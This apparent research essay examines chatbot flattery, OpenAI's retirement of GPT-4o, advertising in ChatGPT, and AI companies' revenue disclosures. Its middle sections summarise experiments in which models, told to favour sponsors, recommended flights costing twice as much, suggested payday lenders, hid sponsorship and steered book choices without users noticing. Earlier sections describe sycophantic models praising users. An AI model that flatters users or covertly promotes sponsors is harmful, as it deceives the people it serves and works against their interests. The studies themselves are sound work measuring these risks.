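It isn't certain that GPT-5 was less empathetic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (March 2026) found no earlier published study that had tested such claims. People may have missed a familiar style, so that any replacement would have felt cold.

Asking for warmth is also different from asking for flattery, since a friend can be warm and still tell someone they are wrong. But the two may be hard to separate in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others finding that training language models to be warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that responds to requests for warmth may therefore produce more flattery than users asked for.

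OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that the company had used their feedback to give newer models a better personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model*, To Vima's licensed copy of a Wall Street Journal article, reports another reason from people briefed on the decision. They said OpenAI officials had acknowledged in internal meetings that the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. By then, a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

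The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could use it, because only subscribers had access and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people, and more than 20,000 signed petitions about the retirement. One man credited the model with talking him out of a suicide attempt, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that other users tried to recreate it.

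### Subscriptions, growth and the missing comparison

All of this except GPT-4o's final retirement happened before OpenAI launched advertising. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Altman was still asking staff to put off work on ads. The April update therefore contradicts the idea that chatbots flatter people only when advertisers pay for their attention. GPT-4o's return also shows that subscribers may press for a warmer model, and that a company may offer it to them in a paid plan.

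But OpenAI also offered a free ChatGPT plan alongside its subscriptions, and it needed to show investors that it was growing. A larger daily audience would also be worth more once OpenAI began to sell ads, so its plans for ads could have influenced it before any appeared. No one has published evidence that they did. OpenAI also hasn't said whether HH raised return visits among subscribers, free users or both.

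Nobody can tell how advertising would have changed this episode, because no comparable company with ads went through the same one. HH tended to prolong conversations, which would have cost a subscription company money but could have earned more for a company with ads. That extra revenue might have made OpenAI slower to withdraw the update. But advertisers might have disliked appearing beside a chatbot that the public was ridiculing and pressed for a faster withdrawal.

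### Awe, warmth or attachment

Some users seem to have felt something like awe. In March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other executives received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human and was revealing the universe's secrets. Others came to believe they were talking to God or to a conscious machine. Those descriptions suggest both vastness and a need to revise one's understanding of the world. But feeling understood is closer to attachment than to awe, and ChatGPT was also telling people their ideas were brilliant. Nobody measured these users' awe, so we cannot tell whether it drew them in or came later, after weeks of flattery.

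For most users, the evidence points more towards warmth than awe. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' choices showed little improvement on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning, according to the Journal report that Low reproduces. Yet people liked them far more than the company had expected. If awe at new abilities had been the reason, the models should have been noticeably more capable.

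OpenAI had once paid more attention to awe. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that before the company began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, its main concern was whether demonstrations such as its image generator DALL-E impressed people. When Turley's team started measuring use in early 2023, some colleagues asked why usage would matter.

The protest over GPT-4o is also hard to explain by awe, which should fade as a chatbot becomes familiar. The protesters wanted the model they already knew rather than GPT-5, which was more likely to astonish people because it was newer and OpenAI presented it as its most advanced model.

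## Experiments with advertising in chatbots

ChatGPT became more flattering before it carried ads, so that episode can't show what advertising does to a chatbot or its users. Several experiments have now tested advertising in chatbots directly. In the largest, people were nearly three times as likely to choose promoted books when a chatbot had instructions to recommend them as when a search page listed them first, and most people didn't notice the promotion. A chatbot that only listed the promoted books first had little effect. No published experiment seems to have tested whether awe or flattery makes advertising more effective.

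### Three kinds of influence

Debates about ads in chatbots often mix up three different things. Suppose the woman with her great-grandfather's letter asks where she can find his service record, and a genealogy website is one of the chatbot company's advertisers. The advertising could affect her in any of these ways:

- Ads beside an answer: the chatbot answers as it would have done anyway, and an ad for the website appears underneath.
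- Paid influence on an answer: the chatbot recommends the website because the website has paid for this, and plays down a free public archive.
- Engagement for the sake of ads: no advertiser affects the answer, but the company has made the chatbot more flattering or more astonishing so that she sends more messages and sees more ads.

A company can prevent paid influence on a chatbot's answers by keeping ads separate from them, as OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT promise. The company still has an incentive to increase engagement, because extra messages bring in more ad revenue even when the ads are separate.

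### Chatbots with instructions to favour sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested paid influence. They list seven ways a chatbot could put the company's interests before the user's:

1. recommending an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheap one
2. suggesting a sponsored product when the user has asked to buy another
3. using lies or flowery language to make a sponsored product look better
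4. hiding the fact that a recommendation is sponsored
5. hiding a sponsored product's flaws
6. sending the user to a sponsored service instead of doing the task
7. recommending a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user

The list draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as telling the truth and staying relevant, and on American rules against deceptive advertising.

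In the main experiments, 23 models acted as assistants on a flight-booking website. Their instructions named three sponsoring airlines to favour. One version included the words "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The model could see two similar flights, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $699. The paper describes the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but with these price ranges it cost more than twice as much on average.

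Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight, and the researchers counted how often the model still brought up the sponsored one.

In two further tests, a general assistant was instructed to promote sponsors when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. In one, the user wanted help with a maths problem that the model could solve on its own, and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. In the other, the user was short of money, for example for a brother's insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans.

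| Model | Recommended the expensive flight | Brought up the sponsored flight during another booking | Advertised an unneeded study service | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 47% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 39% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 25% | 0–1% |

The paper's abstract reports that GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight 94% of the time, but that rate is for poorer customers when the model reasoned before answering. The average over all conditions is 88%. Some other figures are less certain because the paper is inconsistent. Its text reports that Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the sponsored flight to 28% of poorer customers and 50% of richer ones, but the rates in the paper's detailed results average 74%. The paper also gives both 31% and 39% for Gemini 3 Pro's study ads.

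The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. A model may handle one conflict of interest well and another badly. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the four models in the table to recommend the expensive flight and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of its replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

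The models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers whose jobs suggested wealth, such as neurosurgeon, and 49% of the time to those with jobs such as fast-food worker. They responded less consistently to the size of the website's commission. The models seemed to be following an instruction when the customer could afford it, more than trying to earn the company as much as possible.

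Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the instructions also told them to act only in the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

All these rates measure how models behave when a company tells them to favour sponsors, not whether any company does so. The test setup also limited how well the models could behave. In the flight recommendation test, the prompt for runs without reasoning ended with an instruction to add nothing to the suggestion, so the model couldn't mention a much cheaper flight.

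According to *TourMart* (2026), there is no public measure of whether travel assistants already in use steer customers against their own interests. Companies' own A/B tests record whether a customer booked, but not whether the assistant found a better flight or pushed a worse one.

### Newer models and a simple defence

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. Two of the newest, Qwen3.5-9B (released in February 2026) and Qwen3.6-35B (April 2026), recommended it 81% and 73% of the time. No published test seems to cover the latest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

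The exact rates depend on the grader. When three AI graders read the same 1,000 replies, they classed 47%, 65% and 71% as recommending the sponsored flight. They disagreed even more about hidden sponsorship, which one grader found in 5% of replies and the other two in about a third. Wu and colleagues relied on a single AI grader, so the concealment rates they report are rough.

Maier and colleagues also looked for ways customers could protect themselves. The most effective was to ask for a neutral table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one. This cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. Despite the paper's title, the table may have contributed little, since asking only for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule cut the rates to 2% and 7%. Neither request would help people who don't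 suspect advertising, and both would be less useful to people who care about more than price.

The same paper reports that the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials. But it counted any reply containing a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, so a warning against taking one would also count. The researchers read 30 replies and concluded that such miscounts were rare, but 30 is too few to be confident of that.

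### Choosing a book with a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow sponsored recommendations, which tests on models alone can't show. It asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly made one book in five "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

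Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 27% | 4% |
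| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

The search page and the neutral chatbot are close to a test of ads placed beside an answer, although sponsorship did change the order of the results. The difference between the two was not significant, so conversation alone made little difference. The persuasive chatbots, which were instructed to sell something, are a test of paid influence and had a much larger effect.

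The persuasive chatbots praised the sponsored books and matched them to what people said they liked. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Playing down the other books predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored ones, though the researchers did not vary these tactics at random. This may help explain why so few people noticed, since someone reading a flat description can't see the livelier one the chatbot might otherwise have written.

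Participants could exchange their book for $1, and about a third kept it, whichever version they had used. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had used a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point among those who had used the search page. Little was at stake, because the book was free and the sponsored books were on average as good as the others. People might resist more if the sponsored option were a flight at twice the price.

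### Whether labels help

The share who chose a sponsored book was 61% without the labels and warning and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so labels may still have a moderate benefit. The comparison is also imperfect because Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version in a separate experiment two weeks later.

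People may not notice the label on a chatbot's ads. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT. One version had no ads, and the other two worked product recommendations into the answers, with or without a label. The system chose the products by inferring each person's interests from the conversation. About half the people who used the labelled version noticed no ads.

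People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the ads were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company could therefore lose trust by labelling its ads, which gives it a reason to hide them or make the labels inconspicuous. This is risky if users later find out, because participants called the advertising manipulative once the researchers had explained it.

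A clearer warning might work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with British participants, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it intended to persuade them, though it argued about public issues rather than products. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that a "Sponsored" label identifies the book as sponsored without alerting people to how the chatbot is arguing for it. Yet their participants also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and over half still chose a promoted one.

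### Ads that leave the answer alone

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people would prefer to see an ad. They took 258 conversations and placed a short ad before, early in, late in or after the chatbot's answer. The answer's wording stayed the same, so the study tested ads that were separate from the answer, even when they interrupted it. People compared the versions in pairs, making more than 18,000 judgements.

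Versions with more noticeable ads tended to be less popular. Labelling the ad as sponsored shifted people's preference towards having it at the end of the answer. Users and advertisers want different things, since an ad that users barely notice is worth less to the advertiser. However, the participants were comparing finished texts and might have judged the ads differently if they had needed the answers.

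*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 65% considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% considered them acceptable. People seem more willing to accept ads when they get something in return. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (*Psychology & Marketing*) reports four experiments with 1,063 people. In the first, about 300 Americans imagined choosing a ChatGPT plan. When the options were a limited free plan and a full subscription, 66% preferred the free plan. When the options also included a free plan with full features and ads, 70% preferred that one.

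The plan with ads also attracted 18 of the 33 paying subscribers who saw it, which would worry a company that depends on subscriptions. The second experiment added a cheap subscription with fewer ads. Subscribers then gave the full subscription an average desirability rating of 72, against 40 for the free plan with ads. The paper concludes that offering two plans with ads keeps subscribers from downgrading and still encourages free users to upgrade. The evidence that it encourages upgrades is weak, because free users rated the free plan with ads and the limited free plan almost the same, at 54 and 53.

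The other two experiments looked at how intrusive the ads were. In one, 208 people in Britain searched for clothing discounts on an imitation of ChatGPT and saw a text, image or video ad. The format didn't affect how they rated the search. But they found all three formats about equally intrusive, and the "video" was a still image, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether intrusive ads put people off.

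In the last experiment, 228 people had to watch video ads lasting 6 or 30 seconds. When the ads came between a question and its answer, people rated the search experience higher with long ads (2.46) than with short ones (2.16). The paper suggests that short interruptions annoy people without offering them anything, and advises companies to consider longer ads. But the highest rating, 2.85, came from people who saw short ads before or after all their searches, so a company that wants satisfied users might do better not to interrupt them.

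In the paper, "engagement" means how absorbing, worthwhile and pleasant people found the search. The study did not record whether anyone kept using a chatbot, so it can't show how ads affect retention.

### Advertising combined with awe or flattery

In these experiments, the researchers varied the ads, the plans or the instructions to promote a product. They did not test whether making a chatbot more flattering or more impressive led people to see more ads, and they did not measure awe.

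In the book experiment, people who used the chatbots rated the experience higher than people who used the search page, but the neutral chatbot did not lead significantly more people to choose a sponsored book than the search page did. This suggests that a more enjoyable product was not enough to make the promotion work. The persuasive chatbots may have flattered some readers while matching books to their tastes, but Salvi and colleagues analyzed how the chatbots described the books and did not separate out compliments to the reader.

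Researchers could give people either an ordinary chatbot or a flattering one for several weeks. Within each group, some people would see ads beside the answers, some would get paid recommendations and some would have no advertising. The results would show whether flattery only increases the number of ads people see or also makes them follow more of the paid recommendations. If it made them follow more recommendations, the company would have a reason to flatter even users who never sent an extra message. The same design could test awe by replacing the flattering chatbot with one that had a spectacular new ability, provided the study lasted long enough for the novelty to fade.

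## What companies disclose about revenue and use

AI companies regularly announce how many people use their chatbots and how fast their revenue is growing. They seldom publish how long users stay, and almost never why. OpenAI's figures show that ChatGPT's advertising revenue grew from zero in February 2026 to a run rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, about 6% of the company's total. The figures don't show whether the people who saw those ads came back because ChatGPT amazed them, flattered them or helped them.

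### Ten months of ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads to logged-in adults in the United States on 9 February 2026, as it explains in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription at $8 a month. Plus, Pro and the plans for businesses and schools have no ads. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the ads a person has clicked or hidden, so someone asking for recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

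OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. The March figure in the table comes from EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*, and the August figure from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the last two figures at an industry event, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The October count of advertisers and countries comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

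| Date in 2026 | Run rate of ChatGPT ads | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | United States |
| 31 August | $1 billion | More than 40 countries |
| October | | 83 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | |
| After Cyber Monday (30 November) | $3 billion | |

OpenAI's total revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) summarises in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Ads made up 4% of that at their pre-holiday rate and 6% at their Cyber Monday rate.

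Ad revenue per person is small. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. Divided among them, $3 billion a year is $2.50 each, or 21 cents a month. The average for people who see ads must be higher, because the 1.2 billion include subscribers without ads and people in countries where OpenAI doesn't sell them. Still, at 1 cent per answer, the invented figure used earlier to compare revenue models, 21 cents would pay for only 21 answers a month. For now, ads probably cover a small part of what free users cost.

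Subscriptions almost certainly bring in more. OpenAI reported over 50 million consumer subscribers in March, according to the investment site INDmoney. They would bring in $4.8 billion a year if they all paid $8 a month, or $12 billion if they all paid $20. Go costs less in some countries, so the total could be lower than $4.8 billion. Businesses account for more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to the research firm Sacra.

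OpenAI's present income therefore gives it more reason to keep subscribers and business customers than to show people as many ads as possible. Its advertising plans could change that. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports a goal of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, which would be about $83 a year for each of today's weekly users. If OpenAI expects to earn that much from its audience, it has a reason to enlarge the audience now, even at a loss.

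### Paying for clicks

Most ChatGPT advertisers now either pay per click or use bidding designed to produce results such as purchases, according to OpenAI. This affects which conversations are worth most to the company. When advertisers pay per click:

revenue per ad shown = (chance that the user clicks) × (price per click)

If 2% of users click an ad and advertisers pay $3 per click, each ad shown earns an average of 6 cents. If 4% click, revenue doubles with the same number of messages.

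A long conversation about a quarrel with a sister may therefore earn very little, while one question about where to find a soldier's service record could earn several dollars if the user clicks through to a genealogy website. OpenAI's sales pitch to advertisers reflects this by describing people who come to ChatGPT "with clear goals", such as choosing software or planning a renovation, and explain what matters to them.

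Pay-per-click pricing weakens the simplest argument that advertising rewards endless conversation. But it gives the company more to gain from users' trust if people who trust a chatbot are more willing to click on the ads beneath its answers. OpenAI has published no figures on whether satisfied, amazed or flattered users click more.

### Run rates and actual revenue

A run rate scales a recent period's revenue up to a year. Forlini notes that the period can be a quarter, a month or a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its own calculation. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) describes a run rate that combines income from active subscriptions with customers' projected use over a year, based on recent use.

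Anthropic's method of annualizing revenue is better known. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews column that cites a person familiar with the matter. According to that person, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12 and adds the two.

The choice of period matters most for seasonal businesses such as advertising. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* warned in the summer that a run rate isn't much help when revenue fluctuates during the year. At a steady $2 billion a year, ChatGPT ads would earn about $5.5 million a day. Annualizing a single day of $8.2 million would give a run rate of $3 billion. Multiplying 28 days of revenue by 13, with only one day that high, would give $2.03 billion. Friar did not specify the period, and shoppers spend heavily on several days around Cyber Monday, so the effect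 on the run rate may fall between these two examples.

When a company is growing, its run rate also exceeds its actual revenue for the year. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Strong growth pushes OpenAI past $20 billion in annualised revenue*. The Daily Upside, citing CNBC's sources, put OpenAI's full-year revenue at $13.1 billion.

The gap is wider for ads. OpenAI's goal for 2026 was $2.5 billion in ad revenue. If its ad run rate rose in a straight line between the dates in the table and then stayed at $3 billion through the end of the year, ad revenue for 2026 would be about $0.9 billion, roughly a third of the goal, even though the run rate was above $2.5 billion.

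OpenAI's quarterly revenue could add up to roughly the $35 billion total it has projected for the year. The company took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra. If the 50% growth that Landymore reports for the third quarter refers to revenue, that quarter brought in about $10 billion. A fourth quarter at the $50 billion annual pace would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion.

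That $50 billion pace has hardly moved in two months and is about 20% below what OpenAI had expected. The Journal partly blames the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. But GPT-6.2 came out in mid-November, when revenue had already been flat for weeks, so the slowdown is weak evidence that a company stops growing when its latest model fails to astonish people. One of the critics Forlini quotes also preferred a rival for coding, which is a complaint about usefulness.

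### OpenAI's promises about ads

Three weeks before the ads appeared, OpenAI published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), two of which directly concern engagement and trust. Under "answer independence", ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and are always labelled and separate. Under "long-term value", OpenAI promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The other three concern its mission, privacy and users' control over their data. OpenAI also keeps ads away from people it believes are under 18, and from topics such as health and politics.

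The promise about time doesn't cover other kinds of engagement, such as how often people return. A person can spend an hour in ChatGPT in one sitting or in two-minute visits on thirty different days. OpenAI could train its models to shift people from the first pattern to the second without increasing the time they spend. An internal target for daily users, like the one ChatGPT's team had in late 2025, therefore doesn't conflict with the promise.

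Answer independence doesn't rule out flattery either, because the principle covers only paid influence. A chatbot that praises everybody equally, no matter who is advertising, still keeps its answers independent of ads.

Reece (2026), a software developer who blogged on the day of the announcement, doubted that good intentions would last: "once you're making money with ads, it's hard not to optimize for more ads". OpenAI already hopes to let people ask an ad questions before they buy, and wrote in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. A "native" ad usually resembles the content around it. A conversational ad would still be separate from ChatGPT's answer, but some users might find the two harder to tell apart.

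As evidence that the arrangement works, OpenAI reported on 26 March, about six weeks after the launch, "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. In August it said its measures of trust had "remained strong". It didn't name the measures, publish any results or cite an outside audit. Few dismissals could mean that people didn't mind the ads or that they hardly saw them. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, many participants overlooked labelled ads, though those ads were inside the answers and ChatGPT's are below them.

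Outsiders could test answer independence by putting the same shopping questions to accounts with and without ads and comparing how often ChatGPT recommends an advertiser. Because chatbots vary their answers, researchers would need about 1,100 answers from each kind of account to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recommendation rate from 20% to 25%.

The gradual launch allowed another comparison, because from February to August Americans on the free plan saw ads and Britons on the same plan did not. If ChatGPT's answers had begun to favour advertisers only where OpenAI sold ads, the answers in the two countries would have diverged. But neither comparison could reveal a change that OpenAI made for everyone. If the prospect of ad revenue led OpenAI to train a more flattering model, users in both countries would get that model.

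### Anthropic's case against ads

Anthropic made the opposite decision in February 2026. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promised that Claude would carry no sponsored links, no product placements that users hadn't asked for and no answers shaped by advertisers. The company wrote that if a user had trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something.

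Anthropic thinks that even ads that don't affect Claude's answers would create an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it. OpenAI's promise about time spent is an attempt to run ads without that incentive.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Sacra's profile *Anthropic* notes that the company advertised Claude's lack of ads during the Super Bowl. Anthropic also goes too far in writing that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" when someone asks for advice on running shoes or mortgages, because a company that sells subscriptions gains whenever a customer renews, whether out of satisfaction, habit or awe. The promise isn't permanent either, since Anthropic says it will be open about its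 reasons if it ever needs to "revisit this approach".

### Anthropic's share-offering documents

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it joined the stock market in November. Companies that go public must publish audited accounts, so the filing is more reliable than a leaked run rate. The first version showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). An amendment in November extended the figures to September.

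By then, revenue for the year had reached $33.2 billion, according to Sacra's summary. Usage charges brought in $26.3 billion (79%) and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion (21%). The subscription figure includes both individuals and businesses that buy seats for their staff, so it doesn't show consumer revenue separately.

Anthropic has rejected ads but still has an incentive to increase use, since almost four fifths of its income grows with it. Individuals also pay for higher limits, at $20 a month for Claude Pro and $100 or $200 a month for Max plans.

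The filing also reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months and together accounted for 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest, an average of about $230 each. That average mixes people who subscribed for a month with small firms that spent tens of thousands of dollars, so its closeness to the price of a year of Claude Pro means little.

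A figure called net revenue retention sounds like the one that research on awe needs. Anthropic's was about 900%. The usual definition is:

net revenue retention = (revenue now from customers of a year ago) / (revenue from the same customers then)

Suppose a company had 100 customers a year ago who each paid $1. Sixty have left, and the other forty now pay $22.50 each. Revenue from the original group has risen from $100 to $900, so net revenue retention is 900%, even though the company has lost most of those customers. Anthropic may have lost very few, but net revenue retention doesn't measure how many customers stayed. A few large companies that expand their use can outweigh millions of individuals who cancel.

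Sacra's summary gives no retention rate for individual subscribers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from the filing, which concern growth, computing costs, safety and who controls the company. None of them covers consumer retention. Investors have less reason to ask about consumer retention in a business that earns most of its money from companies.

### Five companies compared

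The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, Meta and Character.ai, which makes companion chatbots. Google's user count comes from Sacra. The entries for Meta and Character.ai come from the companies' 2025 announcements, so they are older than the rest.

| Company | Main consumer revenue | Published measure of use | Stated policy on ads and engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, plus ads on the free and Go plans | 1.2 billion weekly users (September 2026) | Ads separate from answers; no optimising for time spent |
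| Google | Ads in Search; subscriptions for Gemini | 1 billion monthly users of the Gemini app (August 2026) | No plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Google DeepMind's chief executive in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Subscriptions | About 40 million smaller customers, including businesses (September 2026) | No ads in Claude; will explain itself if that changes |
| Meta | Ads on Facebook and Instagram | 1 billion monthly users of Meta AI (May 2025) | Uses conversations with Meta AI to personalise ads and posts in most countries (since December 2025) |
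| Character.ai | Subscriptions and ads | About 20 million monthly users (2025) | No open-ended chats for under-18s (since November 2025) |

Under Meta's policy, a chatbot can serve an advertising business without displaying ads itself. If someone talks to Meta AI about hiking, Meta can show them ads for boots on Instagram. Such a company gains from what people reveal as well as from how long they stay, and a chatbot that flatters users or seems to understand everything might lead them to reveal more.

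Companies measure use differently. ChatGPT's figure of 1.2 billion is a weekly count, while Gemini's 1 billion is monthly. A monthly count also includes people who didn't use the product in a given week, so ChatGPT's lead is bigger than these figures suggest. Anthropic's figure counts customers, which leaves out people on the free plan. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* gives comparable forecasts for 2026, when it expects 30% of American internet users to use ChatGPT weekly, 21.8% to use Gemini and 5.4% to use Claude.

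Even matching user counts would not show how much each person uses a product. The woman with her great-grandfather's letter counts as one weekly user whether she asks a single question or spends every evening on the family history. A steady total can also hide heavy churn if as many new users arrive as leave.

None of the totals separates awe from usefulness, because each visit adds the same amount to the count whatever brought the user back.

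### Comparing flattery between companies

Existing tests offer little evidence that companies that sell ads have more sycophantic models, a pattern one might expect if advertising made chatbots more flattering. Jain and colleagues gave disputes to five models. When neither had any context, Google's model sided with the user slightly less often than Anthropic's, although Google sells a great deal of advertising and Anthropic sells none. The two OpenAI models, both released before ChatGPT had ads, differed from each other far more than Google's and Anthropic's did.

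Conlon and Schwardmann also found some sycophancy in the models of all 17 companies they tested, including companies with very different sources of income. The amount can vary greatly between models from the same company.

Even a real difference between two companies would be hard to attribute to how they earn money. Their models differ in size and age, were trained with different raters and instructions about tone, and serve different users. Anthropic depends on programmers, who get little from praise when the code doesn't run, so if Claude is blunter, the reason might be its customers more than its lack of ads. Character.ai's users often want affection from a character, so a warm reply may be what they asked for.

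Comparing the paid and free plans of one product would remove some of these problems. Researchers could put the same disputes to ChatGPT on the free plan, which has ads, and on Plus, which has none. They would have to confirm that both plans used the same model, since free users often get a smaller one. If they did, different answers would suggest that OpenAI instructs the model differently on each plan. Even if the answers matched, ads might still have influenced how OpenAI trained the shared model.

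### Figures that would help

Companies could answer many of these questions with data they probably already collect:

- Retention by model version: the share of new users still active after 30, 90 and 365 days, for those who joined before and after each update, with free users and subscribers separate.
- A/B results for tone: how often people return to a warmer or more flattering version, as OpenAI measured before its April 2025 update but didn't publish.
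- Results from withholding ads: how messages, return visits and cancellations differ between a random group without ads and everybody else on the same plan.
- Signs of checking: how often people open the sources a chatbot cites or catch it in a mistake.

The results for tone would be the most direct evidence of whether ads or subscriptions give a company more reason to flatter. Suppose a flattering version keeps 52% of free users after 30 days and a plainer one keeps 50%, while both keep 90% of subscribers. Flattery would then increase the audience for ads but not subscription income. If the gap appeared only among subscribers, the opposite would be true. Detecting a difference between 50% and 52% takes about 10,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's audience.

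Even with these figures, readers could learn nothing about awe unless the company also asked users how much awe they felt and how useful they found the product.

### Who could compel disclosure

The US Federal Trade Commission has already asked for some of this information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and the maker of Character.ai, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test the chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. Anthropic was not among them. The commission can require companies to answer, but it usually publishes a summary and keeps commercial details confidential. Such inquiries can also take years. The commission sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

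Laws written for chatbots require less disclosure. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Starting in July 2027, it will require operators to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. It does not require them to report retention or tests of tone.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study systemic risks, including harm to mental wellbeing. Researchers could get A/B test results on a chatbot's tone this way only if regulators treated the chatbot as such a service and accepted that the data was necessary for studying one of these risks.

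Companies' internal data on how users respond to their products may first become public through lawsuits. People suing OpenAI over suicides and breakdowns can demand internal documents, and tests of how users responded to GPT-4o would be relevant to their claims. Judges often keep such documents confidential, though some become public when lawyers quote them in filings or at trial.

Securities law has so far produced the most detailed financial disclosures. American regulators also expect listed companies that publish a measure such as active users to define it and explain how they calculate it. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to Forlini. It would then have to publish audited revenue in place of leaked run rates, but it could still withhold user retention figures for each model version unless regulators considered them important to investors.
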